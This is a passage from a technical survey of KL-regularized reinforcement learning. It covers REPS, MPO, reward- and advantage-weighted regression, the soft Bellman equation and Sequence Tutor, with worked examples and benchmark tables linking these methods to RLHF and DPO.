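In this equation, b(s) is the logarithm of the state's normalizing constant. Peters and colleagues, who print the equation, describe b(s) as a baseline similar to the mean of the Bellman error. In the three-response example at β = 1, b(s) is 1.027, while the mean reward is 0.7. The log-probability of A therefore falls by 1.027, that of B falls by 0.027, and that of C rises by 0.973.

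Moving the policies to the other side gives

δ(s,a) = β log( π_new(a|s)/π_old(a|s) ) + β b(s).

With a single choice and the reward in place of δ, this equation becomes r(x,y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x), the identity that DPO uses. "Relative Entropy Policy Search" therefore contained the necessary algebra in 2010, but used it to give an intuitive explanation of the update, in which an action becomes more likely if its Bellman error exceeds the baseline. REPS computes a policy from rewards, so there was no reason to treat the policy as known and the reward as unknown. In a sequential problem, inverting the equation would have given the Bellman error, and the reward would still have had to be separated from the state values.

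### What REPS could do

Peters and colleagues first tested REPS on three small problems with known solutions. The first was a two-state problem with the same rewards as Kakade's. The second was a chain of five states. Going back to the start gives a reward of 2 at any time, while moving forward gives nothing until the last state, which gives 10 per step. The third joined two such chains at the first state, with final rewards of 10 and 5, and gave a reward of 2 for entering the worse chain. They say they made this problem harder to bring out the advantage of REPS over incremental methods.

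They compared REPS with ordinary and natural policy gradients, both tuned for best performance, and averaged the results over 150 runs from the same random starting policies. REPS did best on all three problems. The natural gradient came second, and the ordinary gradient improved very slowly. These results are good evidence that an exact KL-limited step can get past places where small steps stall, but the largest problem has only nine states.

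The next test was mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. With the same features, REPS learned in fewer policy updates than SARSA, an established method that learns action values from the differences between successive predictions. *Relative Entropy Policy Search* attributes this to a value estimate that converges faster and to the multiplication by the old policy. Because of that multiplication, an action that keeps doing badly loses probability at every update.

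The robotics test was simulated table tennis. The robot had a large library of strokes, and REPS trained the network that selected and blended them, with a reward of 1 for each successful hit and 0 for a miss. Starting from a policy that succeeded about 24% of the time, learning stalled early at about 39%. With a better starting policy, it reached as much as 59%. These results show that REPS can improve a stroke selector, but the paper doesn't compare it with a competing method on this task.

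REPS was supposed to prevent early stalling. It can still stall, probably because the limit applies to each update separately and the reference moves along with the policy. As with exponential weights, small steps add up, so the policy eventually concentrates on the best of what it has sampled. This is harmless with perfect information. *A unified view of entropy-regularized Markov decision processes* (2017) identifies REPS as a form of mirror descent and concludes that it converges to the optimal policy in the paper's setting, but a robot working from a limited sample of strokes has no such guarantee.

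In the workshop abstract *Reinforcement Learning by Relative Entropy Policy Search* (2010), Peters, Mülling and Altun promised results from a real robot learning to return balls. In *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Information Loss* (2011), they added new robotics evaluations and a version of the method that uses a model of the environment.

Other researchers later built on the dual. *Logistic Q-Learning* (2020) turns it into a convex loss for training action values, replacing the usual squared error, which is not convex. Gradients of the dual estimated from samples are biased, and *Near Optimal Policy Optimization via REPS* (2021) derives convergence rates for REPS despite this bias. The paper also has to prove separately that a nearly optimal solution of the dual leads to a nearly optimal policy.

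### Maximum a posteriori policy optimization

The best-known successor to REPS in deep learning is maximum a posteriori policy optimization (MPO), which Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues developed at DeepMind (*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, 2018). They began with a fixed KL penalty but replaced it with a limit on the KL divergence, because a good penalty weight is hard to choose. Each round of MPO has three steps.

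1. **Evaluate actions.** Train a network Q(s,a) on stored experience to predict the discounted future reward of an action, assuming that the current policy makes all later choices.
2. **Reweight actions.** For each state in a batch of stored experience, draw several new actions from the current policy and weight them by exp(Q(s,a)/β). Choose β to keep the average divergence within ε, which was 0.1 nats in the experiments.
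3. **Update the policy.** Train the policy network to imitate the weighted actions, a form of weighted regression, with a second KL limit on how much the network may change.

The second step minimizes the dual

g(β) = βε + β E_s[ log Z(s) ], with Z(s) = E_{a∼π_ref}[ exp(Q(s,a)/β) ],

where π_ref is the current policy. With one state, and the reward in place of Q, this is exactly the calculation in the table above.

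REPS optimizes the frequencies of states and actions together. MPO takes the states from stored experience as given and optimizes only the choice of action in each one. It also holds Q fixed during the step, so it solves the one-shot problem at every state and accounts for the effect on later choices in the next round. Z(s) is then easy to estimate because the Q network can score any number of actions in the same state, whereas a robot would have to return to that state to try each one. Abdolmaleki and colleagues call this difference from REPS crucial, since it reduces the noise in the estimate and lets the method learn entirely from old data. The accuracy of the weights then depends on that of the Q network.

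The letter q stands for the reference distribution in REPS and the improved policy in MPO. Both papers use η where this report uses β.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested MPO on 18 simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole to making a humanoid run, and used the same KL limits for all of them. On average, MPO reached its best performance on a task in fewer than 1,000 attempts. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, PPO, the algorithm later used for InstructGPT, needed about a million attempts to reach a performance that MPO matched in about 70,000.

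Much of that advantage comes from reusing old data, which PPO doesn't do, so a comparison with methods that also reuse data is better evidence about the KL limit. When the team replaced the limit with a hand-set entropy bonus, the method did well if they tuned the bonus for each task, but no single setting worked reliably across tasks. When they kept a KL limit but updated the policy network directly, without the exponential weights, learning slowed but the final score barely dropped. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence for limiting divergence than for using the closed-form solution to do it.

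The team also ran MPO on five Atari games without changing the KL limits. MPO matched the best earlier method on Pong, with a score of 20.9, but scored 10,317 on Q*bert, where the best earlier method had scored 23,784.

*V-MPO* (2019) adapted MPO to fresh data by using advantages in place of Q. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022) used MPO itself, again treating the temperature as a Lagrange multiplier. *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to human preferences over language-model responses, more than a year after DPO. Its method makes good responses more likely and bad ones less likely while keeping the model near π_ref, and unlike DPO, it doesn't need paired responses. In the exact derivation, the strength of the KL term depends on a normalizing constant that varies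 by prompt, but the paper uses a single tuned value for all prompts.

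## Fitting a network to the optimum by weighted regression

MPO ends each round by training a network to imitate weighted actions. Other researchers had been building learning methods on that step since 2007. The step turns the formula for π* into a supervised learning problem that doesn't require computing Z.

### From the formula to a supervised loss

The network in training, π_θ, should come as close as possible to π*. One way to measure closeness is KL(π* ‖ π_θ), with the optimum in first place. For a single prompt,

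KL(π* ‖ π_θ) = Σ_y π*(y) log π*(y) − Σ_y π*(y) log π_θ(y).

The first sum doesn't depend on the network. Substituting the formula for π* into the second shows that minimizing the divergence means maximizing

(1/Z) Σ_y π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) log π_θ(y).

This is an average over responses from the reference policy, so we can sample responses from that policy, weight each by exp(r/β), and train the network to maximize their weighted log-likelihood. With one prompt, 1/Z multiplies the whole sum and doesn't change which policy maximizes it. This step is called a projection because it finds the policy nearest to π* among those the network can represent.

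In the three-response example at β = 1, a thousand draws from the reference contain about 500 A's, 300 B's and 200 C's. Multiplying these counts by the weights 1, 2.72 and 7.39 gives 500, 815 and 1,478. Dividing by their total gives the optimal probabilities, 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The calculation doesn't use Z or the reference probabilities, because the reference affects it only through how often each response is drawn.

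Weighted regression minimizes KL(π* ‖ π), whereas a policy's shortfall from the best value of the KL-regularized objective is β KL(π ‖ π*). Minimizing either divergence leads to π* if the network can represent it, but otherwise the two can give very different policies. Suppose a robot arm can reach around a post on the left or on the right, and π* uses each route half the time. A policy that draws its actions from a single bell curve can't represent both routes. Minimizing KL(π ‖ π*) would give a policy that takes one of them, while weighted regression would average the two and send the arm into the post.

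### Reward-weighted regression

In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) supplied the theory behind the earliest of these methods. They showed when a learning rule that Hinton had proposed in 1989 is sure to raise the average return, even if it makes large changes to the parameters. In their proof, they treat the rule as a form of expectation-maximization (EM), a standard way to fit statistical models with hidden quantities by alternating between estimating those quantities and refitting the model.

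Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, generalized the idea for robots. Take n recorded actions a_i in states s_i with rewards r_i, and let u be a function that turns each reward into a positive number. Any positive weights q_i that sum to one satisfy

log Σ_i π_θ(a_i|s_i) u(r_i) ≥ Σ_i q_i log( π_θ(a_i|s_i) u(r_i) / q_i ).

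The left side is the logarithm of the transformed return, which the robot should increase. Each round raises the right side in two steps.

1. **Reweight.** Choose the q_i that make the two sides equal, which are proportional to π_θ(a_i|s_i) u(r_i). If the current policy produced the data, its likely actions already appear more often, so the weights reduce to u(r_i) / Σ_j u(r_j).
2. **Refit.** Choose the θ that maximizes Σ_i q_i log π_θ(a_i|s_i). If the policy is a bell curve around a linear function of the state, this is weighted least squares, which has an exact solution.

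Rewards in this problem have no lower limit, so Peters and Schaal needed a transformation that is always positive. They chose u(r) = τ exp(−τr), which falls as r rises and so makes sense only if r is a cost. If r is a reward instead, the sign flips, and with β = 1/τ each action's weight is proportional to exp(r/β). A KL penalty toward the previous policy would give the same weights, although the derivation contains no such penalty.

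The method also sets the temperature β from the data. After each round, β becomes the weighted average cost of the recorded actions, so the policy gets greedier as that average falls. On a toy problem with one state variable and one action variable, this made learning four times as fast as with a fixed temperature. Unlike REPS, the method doesn't limit how far the policy can move in one round.

The robot's task was to find joint motor commands that give its hand a desired acceleration. An arm with spare joints can do this in infinitely many ways, and the reward was higher for commands closer to a default. To gather data, the arms first moved at random between joint positions. The program treated the acceleration the hand achieved as the desired one, then fitted a mapping from accelerations to commands, giving more weight to commands closer to the default.

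Peters and Schaal faced a version of the post problem, because the average of two workable commands may not work. They divided the arm's positions and velocities into small regions where averaging is harmless and trained a linear controller with its own temperature in each region.

In simulation, a three-joint arm learned to trace a figure eight after about two hours of training, with motor commands almost identical to the analytical optimum. A seven-joint arm traced it almost as well after about six hours, but its commands were further from the optimum. Tests on a physical arm were still in progress. The paper compares the controllers with the exact solution but not with other learning methods on these arms.

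### Advantage-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression did poorly with neural networks. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (AWR), kept its simplicity but changed the weights and the data. Each round of AWR collects new experience, stores it with older experience and runs two regressions.

1. **Value.** Train V(s) to predict the return that followed each visit to state s, by minimizing the squared error.
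2. **Policy.** Train π(a|s) to imitate the stored actions, weighting each by exp((R − V(s))/β), where R is the return that followed it.

The difference R − V(s) is an estimate of the action's advantage.

The derivation starts from the expected improvement over the policy that collected the data, which is the average advantage of the new policy's actions. It takes the states from the old data, an approximation that holds only while the two policies are similar, and so it also limits their average KL divergence. A Lagrange multiplier β then gives

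π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( A(s,a)/β ) / Z(s),

where A(s,a) is the advantage. Projecting π* onto the network gives the policy regression.

In AWR, π_ref is the mixture of policies that generated the data in the replay buffer. The buffer keeps the 50,000 most recent time steps and each round adds about 2,000, so π_ref mixes roughly the last 25 policies. Peng and colleagues tried buffer sizes from 5,000 to 500,000. Small buffers could make training unstable, while large ones kept it stable but could slow it down, since the policy has to stay near a reference that itself changes slowly.

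REPS and MPO calculate β in every round. AWR fixes it at 0.05 and caps the weights at 20, because very large weights can make the gradients explode. At β = 0.05, an action with an advantage of 0.15 reaches the cap, and all actions with larger advantages get the same weight. In the three-response example, the average reward is 0.7, so B and C both hit the cap. The regression then gives B 60% and C 40%, although the exact optimum almost always chooses C.

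Another round would correct this if it used the new policy as its reference. The average reward would be 1.4, B would fall below it, and C would become the most likely action. With capped weights, the policy can still improve by repeatedly selecting above-average actions, but its probabilities no longer follow the formula's proportions.

### What AWR achieved

Peng and colleagues compared AWR with established methods on simulated control tasks, averaging final returns over five runs. Soft actor-critic (SAC) was one of the strongest methods that reuse old data.

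| Task | Reward-weighted regression | PPO | SAC | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,400 | 4,920 | 9,297 | 9,136 |
| Walker2d | 406 | 2,617 | 5,805 | 5,813 |
| Hopper | 605 | 1,391 | 2,769 | 3,405 |
| Ant | 181 | 1,161 | 5,909 | 5,067 |
| Humanoid | 509 | 695 | 8,048 | 4,996 |

AWR came close to SAC on most tasks using only regression, though it needed more experience and scored well below SAC on Humanoid. It beat the older reward-weighted method by a wide margin on every task in the table.

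The margin was smaller in a second set of tests, in which simulated characters copied motion-capture recordings. On a scale from 0 to 1, reward-weighted regression scored 0.05 on a humanoid's spin kick and AWR scored 0.77. Both scored 0.86 on a dog's trot. Reward-weighted regression could therefore train a neural network on some hard problems, but not reliably.

There is no comparison with MPO, because Peng and colleagues couldn't reproduce its published performance.

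AWR was also tested with parts removed one at a time. Performance fell most without the stored experience or without V(s). It fell less when plain observed returns replaced returns blended with value predictions.

In the last experiment, AWR learned from a fixed dataset without collecting new data. The dataset for each task held a million time steps recorded from a policy trained with SAC. AWR matched or beat the recorded policies and did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two more complicated methods designed for fixed data. Plain imitation also did well on these datasets, often beating standard reinforcement learning, so AWR's weights explain only part of its performance.

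### The missing normalizing constant

With many states, the projection minimizes an average divergence, and each state has its own constant. Apart from a term that the network can't affect, the exact loss is

−E_s[ (1/Z(s)) E_{a∼π_ref}[ exp(A(s,a)/β) log π_θ(a|s) ] ].

In their appendix, Peng and colleagues define Z(s) and include it in the KL divergence to be minimized, but drop it from the next line without comment. The two lines aren't equivalent, because 1/Z(s) varies between states and can't be moved outside the average. Dropping this factor multiplies each state's share of the loss by Z(s).

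An example with two states shows how much this can matter. Both states have the responses and reference probabilities of the earlier example, β is 1, and every reward is 3 points higher in the second state than in the first.

| | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for A, B and C | 0, 1, 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| Optimal probabilities | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
| Average of the raw weights exp(r/β) | 2.79 | 56.1 |
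| Average reward | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| Average weight after subtracting the average reward | 1.387 | 1.387 |

The best policy is the same in both states, but raw weights make State 2 count twenty times as much as State 1. This does no lasting harm if the network can fit both states, but otherwise it will fit State 1 less closely. Subtracting the average reward removes the difference in weighting and leaves a factor of 1.387 in both states, which only rescales the loss.

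Peng and colleagues say V(s) comes from maximizing expected improvement instead of expected return, and they call it crucial. In the exact solution, the choice of objective makes no difference because V(s) cancels, as it does in REPS. V(s) matters in AWR because AWR omits Z(s), and the experiment that removed V(s) in effect tested normalizing each state.

The cap on the weights may have exaggerated the result. Without V(s), AWR's standard settings give every return above 0.15 the same maximum weight, so the method comes close to plain imitation of all the stored data.

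After the average is subtracted, states where the choice of action matters more still get extra weight, which might be useful. For example, if the rewards in State 2 were 0, 2 and 4, its average weight after the subtraction would be 3.36, 2.4 times that of State 1.

*AWAC* (2020) contains the fullest defense of leaving out Z(s). Its method, advantage-weighted actor-critic, uses AWR's policy update with a different estimate of the advantage. The paper's main argument is that Z(s) affects only the relative weight of states, not of actions within a state. The states in the data already differ from those the new policy will visit, so preserving their proportions exactly has little benefit.

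The paper also reports an experiment on three simulated robot-hand tasks, in which one version of the method estimated Z(s) from ten sampled actions.

| Task | Success without Z(s) | Success with estimated Z(s) |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning a pen | 98% | 84% |
| Opening a door | 95% | 0% |
| Moving an object | 54% | 0% |

These results show that a bad estimate of Z(s) is worse than none, but they don't show that the correct value would hurt. The formula in *AWAC* averages over actions from the policy being trained, while the exact constant averages over actions from the reference. The formula also ends with the average advantage instead of the average exponentiated advantage, presumably a misprint, since a policy's average advantage over itself is zero.

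Ten samples are also very few. In the three-response example at β = 0.3, the temperature used for these tasks, ten draws from the reference miss C about one time in nine. When they do, the estimate of Z is at least 5.9 times too low, so the state gets at least 5.9 times too much weight.

*Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) kept Z(s) in its derivation and showed that the simpler loss without Z(s) is still an exact projection of π*, but with each state weighted in proportion to Z(s). *AWAC* therefore unfairly includes this paper in its criticism that earlier work generally dropped Z(s) without specific justification.

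Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020) give another reason in *Critic Regularized Regression*, which is that Z(s) is hard to evaluate from a fixed dataset alone. They describe subtracting V(s) as an approximate normalization for each state.

Robotics researchers had little reason to look for a way to cancel Z(s) exactly, because the baseline removed most of its effect and the remainder only changed how much weight each state received in the regression.

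### Learning from other people's data

Weighted regression needs recorded actions but not the probabilities with which they were chosen, so it suits records of human behavior. Wang, Xiong and colleagues designed the MARWIL method for such data and used it to train an AI player on millions of replays of *King of Glory*, a Chinese mobile game. In one-on-one matches, the player reached the level of an experienced human, according to the company's private test.

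In a driving simulator, MARWIL scored 9,492 at its best setting, compared with 7,152 for a policy-gradient method and 2,710 for plain imitation. The data came from ten runs by a good rule-based driver and ten by a driver that acted at random. MARWIL doesn't always outperform imitation, however. *BAIL* (2019) compared methods for fixed datasets on simulated locomotion and found that its own version of MARWIL did about as well as plain imitation.

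MARWIL and AWR weight an action by the return that followed it, so they give too much weight to actions with uncertain outcomes, as REPS does when it relies on single transitions. Wang, Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The first pays 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the second always pays 0.9. Two-thirds of the recorded plays are on the first machine. Weighting plays by their exponentiated returns then favors the worse machine at every temperature, because each of its wins gets more weight than a payment of 0.9.

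At AWR's temperature of 0.05, uncapped weights would give the first machine 88% of the plays, while the exact optimum, which uses average payoffs, would give it less than 0.1%. AWR's cap would reduce the error by giving payoffs of 1 and 0.9 the same weight, so each machine would get half the plays.

*AWAC* and *Critic Regularized Regression* both address this by computing the advantage from a Q function like MPO's, which averages out the luck. The Q function also saved data in the *AWAC* experiments, where AWR and similar methods without one learned about ten times more slowly on HalfCheetah. But Q can be badly wrong about actions that aren't in the data. Weighted regression limits the damage because the policy trains only on recorded actions.

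*AWAC* also explains why its method uses KL(π* ‖ π_θ) rather than KL(π_θ ‖ π*). The latter requires the reference probability of each action, so using recorded data requires fitting a model of the policy that produced the data. In the paper's experiments, such models became less accurate as new experience came in, and methods that relied on them improved slowly. The log-ratio reward also needs reference probabilities, which are easy to obtain from a language model but not from a mixture of human demonstrations and old robot policies.

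The exact exponential may matter less than favoring better actions. Wang, Xiong and colleagues proved that a policy is at least as good as the old one if it raises the log-probability of actions by an amount that increases with their advantage, whether or not the increase is linear. Wang, Novikov and colleagues tested a cruder rule, which imitates every action with a positive estimated advantage and ignores the rest. It had a higher average score than exponential weights on six of nine simulated tasks and a lower one on the other three. On the hardest locomotion task, making a humanoid run, exponential weights scored 586 and the cruder rule scored 412.

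*CAWR* (2025), a paper on making these methods robust to corrupted data, treats reward-weighted regression, AWR, AWAC and a later method called implicit Q-learning as one family. The symbols still vary from paper to paper.

| Source | Reference π_ref | Temperature β | Normalizing constant Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters and Schaal | the previous policy | 1/τ | a sum over samples |
| Wang, Xiong and colleagues | π | 1/β | exp(−C(s)) |
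| Peng and colleagues | μ | β | Z(s), then omitted |
| *AWAC* | π_β | λ | Z(s), then omitted |
| Wang, Novikov and colleagues | μ_B | β | Z(s), approximated with V(s) |

In *AWAC*, the β in π_β stands for the stored data and has nothing to do with temperature.

### Why bad samples teach so little

All the exponential weights are positive, so training on an action that turned out badly still makes it more likely, though its weight is small. It loses probability only if better actions from the same state outweigh it. In the three-response example at β = 1, A's advantage is −0.7, so its weight is 0.50. If A is the only response in the data, the regression drives its probability to 1. A lower temperature would shrink A's weight and its influence on the network, but training on A would still not lower its probability. A policy-gradient update on A would lower it, because the update is multiplied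 by the advantage itself, which can be negative.

*Q-Value Weighted Regression* (Kozakowski, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) proved a general version of this. If no state appears in the data with two different actions, AWR's policy update converges to a policy that copies the data, whatever the rewards were. This condition almost always holds in continuous control and with camera images, since the exact same state hardly ever recurs.

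They built a small game to show the effect. The state is a row of N bits, and the player flips one bit per turn for five turns. Turning a 0 into a 1 gains a point and the reverse loses one, so the best possible score is 5. AWR's scores began to fall at N = 8, which allows 1,280 states. With 20 to 30 bits, it struggled to gain even one point.

Kozakowski and colleagues changed the method so that it samples several actions from the policy in each stored state and weights them with a Q function, much as MPO does. The new version still did well with 30 bits. It can compare a bad action with alternatives that were never tried in that state.

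The theorem makes AWR look worse than it is in practice, because it assumes a network that fits each state separately. Real networks tend to treat similar states alike, so a good action in one state can outweigh a bad action in a similar one. This probably explains why AWR did well on continuous control, where nearly every state is unique. In the bit-flipping game, the network would have to learn the rule from very little data.

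If bad samples contribute so little, training can save time by skipping most of them. *Learning to Fold* (2026), which describes a prizewinning entry in a robot garment-folding competition, uses the weights to sample training data instead of putting them in the loss. It limits advantages to between −2 and 2 and picks each video frame with probability proportional to the exponential of its advantage. The best frames therefore come up about 55 times as often as the worst, and little time is spent decoding images from poor frames.

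### Weighted regression on language models

The method suits language models well because training on weighted responses requires only a small change to ordinary supervised fine-tuning. *RLHF in an SFT Way* (2025) derives a reward-weighted form of fine-tuning from the optimal policy of RLHF, as an alternative to PPO.

*YIELD* (2026) applies AWR to a conversational agent that draws information out of people. The agent trains on recorded dialogues, with more weight on utterances that led to more information later in the conversation. A linear layer added to the language model estimates V(s) by predicting the return. Training updates only this layer and a small set of added parameters.

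*Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* proves that, for a fixed prompt, reward-weighted fine-tuning is exactly the projection of π* onto the network. Z(x) is a constant in that case. Over a dataset with many prompts, leaving out Z(x) gives some prompts more weight than others, as it does with a robot's states.

The problem can be worse for language models when the reward comes from human comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model leaves the level of the reward undetermined for each prompt, so a reward model may add an arbitrary point to the score of every response to one prompt but not to another. At β = 0.1, that point multiplies the prompt's weight by about 22,000. Subtracting the average reward of several responses to the same prompt removes the arbitrary point, but this is impossible when the dataset has only one response per prompt.

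## KL control on sequence models, from melodies to RLHF

Weighted regression works only if the data already contain good responses. KL control, the branch of control theory that balances task reward against divergence from a prior policy, approaches the same optimum by predicting future reward at every step. Researchers applied it to melodies in 2017 and to chatbots in 2019. Later in 2019, researchers used its divergence penalty when training language models on human preferences.

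### Four versions of KL control

Todorov (2006), in *Linearly-solvable Markov decision problems*, looked for control problems with exact solutions. Without control, a system moves from state i to state j with probability p_ij. The controller can multiply each p_ij by a factor exp(u_j), provided the new probabilities sum to one, and the penalty is the KL divergence of the new probabilities from the old. Todorov interprets u_j as the price the controller promises to pay if the system moves to j, so the KL divergence is the expected payment. Since u_j is the logarithm of the new probability over the old one, it is the log-ratio reward at a temperature of 1.

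Each state also has a cost q(i). If v(i) is the lowest expected total cost from state i onward, and z(i) = exp(−v(i)), the solution is

p*_ij = p_ij z(j) / Σ_k p_ik z(k), with z(i) = exp(−q(i)) Σ_j p_ij z(j).

The first equation is the exponentiated-reward policy with −v(j) in place of the reward. The second is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it. It is linear in z, without the usual maximum or minimum over actions, so repeated matrix multiplication can solve it.

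Todorov also derived Z-learning, which estimates z by observing the uncontrolled system. Z-learning converged as fast as Q-learning in a small maze and clearly faster in a larger one. But an uncontrolled system may rarely reach good states, just as a reference policy may rarely produce the best response. In *Dynamical System Optimization*, Todorov (2025) recalls that learning from the latest controlled system was much faster.

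Kappen, Gómez and Opper (2009), in *Optimal control as a graphical model inference problem*, wrote the same problem for whole trajectories. If q is the distribution of trajectories without control and R is a trajectory's total state cost, the optimum is

p*(trajectory) = q(trajectory) exp(−R(trajectory)) / Z,

and the lowest achievable cost is −log Z. Finding the best control is then a problem in probabilistic inference, a view that language-model researchers took up in 2022, and standard inference algorithms can compute or approximate the answer. They were expensive even on puzzles. To stack four blocks on six locations in eleven steps, the exact algorithm needed about 15 gigabytes of memory. Of two approximate algorithms, one failed to converge on larger puzzles, and the other found a correct plan every time but took longer.

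Both papers assume that the controller can set the probabilities of the next state directly. Rawlik, Toussaint and Vijayakumar (2010), in *Approximate Inference and Stochastic Optimal Control*, objected that this is often impossible. Suppose a robot pushes a block that slides left or right with equal probability, no matter how the robot pushes it. The formula assigns a higher probability to the better side, but no push can achieve that.

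Their own method penalizes the robot's actions, using the previous policy as the reference. The new policy is proportional to exp(Ψ), where Ψ is the sum of the old policy's log-probability and the future reward. Because the reference changes with every update, they conjectured that the policy would converge to the optimum without the penalty. Later work usually cites the conference version, *On Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning by Approximate Inference* (2012).

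In *Taming the Noise in Reinforcement Learning via Soft Updates*, Fox, Pakman and Tishby (2015) proposed G-learning to correct a bias in Q-learning, which uses the highest of several noisy value estimates and so tends to use one that is too high. G-learning penalizes divergence from a simple reference policy while the estimates are poor, then weakens the penalty as data accumulate, until the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. Fox and colleagues noted that the reference policy could also encode knowledge, such as a low probability of walking into walls, though they used a uniform one in their examples.

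For both groups, then, the penalty was a temporary aid to learning.

### The soft Bellman equation for text

The objection about the sliding block doesn't apply to text. Adding a token a to the prompt and text so far, s, always gives the next state sa, so choosing a token means choosing the next state. *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control* relies on the same fact when it replaces the system's dynamics with the policy in Todorov's equations. According to the tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018), maximum-entropy control is equivalent to exact inference when actions have deterministic outcomes, and to approximate inference when they don't.

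Let V(s) be the most future reward, net of the KL penalty, that any policy can expect from s. A token earns an immediate reward r(s,a), which is often zero until the response ends, and leads to a state worth V(sa). So

V(s) = max_π Σ_a π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + V(sa) − β log( π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s) ) ].

This is the one-shot problem with r(s,a) + V(sa) as the reward, so the earlier derivation gives the answer:

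π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (r(s,a) + V(sa))/β ) / Z(s),

V(s) = β log Z(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( (r(s,a) + V(sa))/β ).

The last line is the soft Bellman equation, and V(s) is the soft value. It is zero once the response is complete.

In the three-response example, once the reference has generated "The", it continues to A with probability 5/7 and to C with probability 2/7. At β = 1, the soft value there is log(5/7 + 2/7 × e²) = 1.039, between the average reward of 0.571 and the maximum of 2. The soft value after the word "A", which leads only to B, is 1. Before the first word, the soft value is log(0.7 × e^1.039 + 0.3 × e) = 1.027, which is log Z for the whole problem.

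At the prompt, V(x) is therefore β log Z(x). The equation replaces one sum over every possible response with a sum over the vocabulary at each token. This would make V practical to compute in a maze, where many paths cross the same square and a computer needs to value each square only once. But two texts that begin differently never become the same text, so every possible beginning is a separate state. There are too many to compute V for each one, so a network has to estimate it from the beginnings it was trained on.

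The control papers mostly use costs, which is why their rewards have a minus sign here.

| Source | Reward r | Reference π_ref | Temperature β | Normalizing constant Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Todorov (2006) | −q | p_ij | 1 | Σ_k p_ik z(k) |
| Kappen and colleagues | −R | q | 1 | Z(x⁰) |
| Rawlik and colleagues | −C | the previous policy | 1 | exp(Ψ̄) |
| Fox and colleagues | −c | ρ | 1/β | a sum, written out |

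Todorov's q is a cost, whereas the q of Kappen and colleagues is the reference.

### Sequence Tutor

*Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2017) brought KL control to neural networks that generate sequences. A network trained to predict the next note of a melody tends to produce melodies that wander and repeat themselves. Rules of composition can correct this, but no set of rules fully describes good music, so a network that maximizes a score for following them may lose what it learned from real songs. Jaques and colleagues therefore used a frozen copy of the pretrained network as a reference.

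Their objective is

E[r]/c − KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the reward and the divergence cover the whole sequence. Multiplying by c gives the KL-regularized objective with β = c.

Jaques and colleagues also considered reward-augmented maximum likelihood, a method close to weighted regression that other researchers had developed for translation. It trains a model on outputs that differ slightly from a correct answer, in proportion to their exponentiated reward. This requires a supply of good outputs, and they noted that finding such outputs is the entire problem in music and chemistry.

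They compared three learning methods. In each, a network starts from the pretrained weights and estimates the value of every possible next note. It trains on stored sequences to match a target computed one step ahead.

**Q-learning with a log-prior reward.** The simplest version adds log π_ref(a|s) to r(s,a)/β and applies ordinary Q-learning. It rewards notes that are likely under the pretrained network but omits the other half of the KL penalty, −log π(a|s), which rewards variety. The optimal policy is therefore deterministic. In the three-response example, it always answers C at β = 1. At very large β, it would always answer A, the most likely response under the reference, instead of approaching the reference distribution.

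To get varied melodies, Jaques and colleagues trained the network this way and then sampled notes from a softmax of its values, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to one. For a single choice, this recovers π* exactly, because the softmax of log π_ref + r/β is the exponentiated-reward policy. Over several steps, it is only approximate, because the values are calculated as if all later choices will be the best ones. The error can be small, as in the example, where the three responses get probabilities of 0.163, 0.356 and 0.481 instead of the exact 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529.

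**Ψ-learning.** This version keeps the whole penalty. Its values are

Ψ(s,a) = log π_ref(a|s) + ( r(s,a) + V(sa) )/β,

and the soft Bellman equation then gives

π*(a|s) = exp Ψ(s,a) / Σ_b exp Ψ(s,b), with V(s)/β = log Σ_b exp Ψ(s,b).

The policy is a softmax of the learned values. A language model already has this form, since it applies a softmax to one number per token. Adding the same constant to every output doesn't change the probabilities, so the overall level of an ordinary language model's outputs is arbitrary. Ψ-learning uses that level to represent the soft value, which is the logarithm of the sum of the outputs' exponentials. In the example, Ψ is 0.682 for "The" and −0.204 for "A", so the softmax gives "The" a probability of 71%, and the soft value at the prompt is 1.027.

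One set of outputs therefore serves as both policy and value function, linked by

log π*(a|s) = Ψ(s,a) − V(s)/β.

Path consistency learning, also from 2017, turns a relation of this kind into a training loss. Jaques and colleagues used their relation to get a policy from rewards.

The pretrained network is also a sensible starting point. Without rewards, the correct Ψ is log π_ref, so training only has to add the effect of the rewards.

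The third version, **G-learning**, trains a network G to estimate the part of Ψ that excludes log π_ref. To pick each note, it multiplies exp(G) by the reference probability. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same policy as Ψ-learning.

### Melodies and molecules

The melody network learned from 30,000 songs and chose among 38 actions. The reward came from rules such as staying in key, resolving large leaps and repeating short motifs. Jaques and colleagues set β to 0.5, mainly because they liked how the results sounded. They generated 100,000 melodies from each model.

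| Measure | Pretrained | Q | Ψ | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes in excessively repeated runs | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes outside the key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |
| Large leaps that resolve | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Melodies starting on the key's home note | 0.9% | 28.8% | 28.7% | 0.0% |
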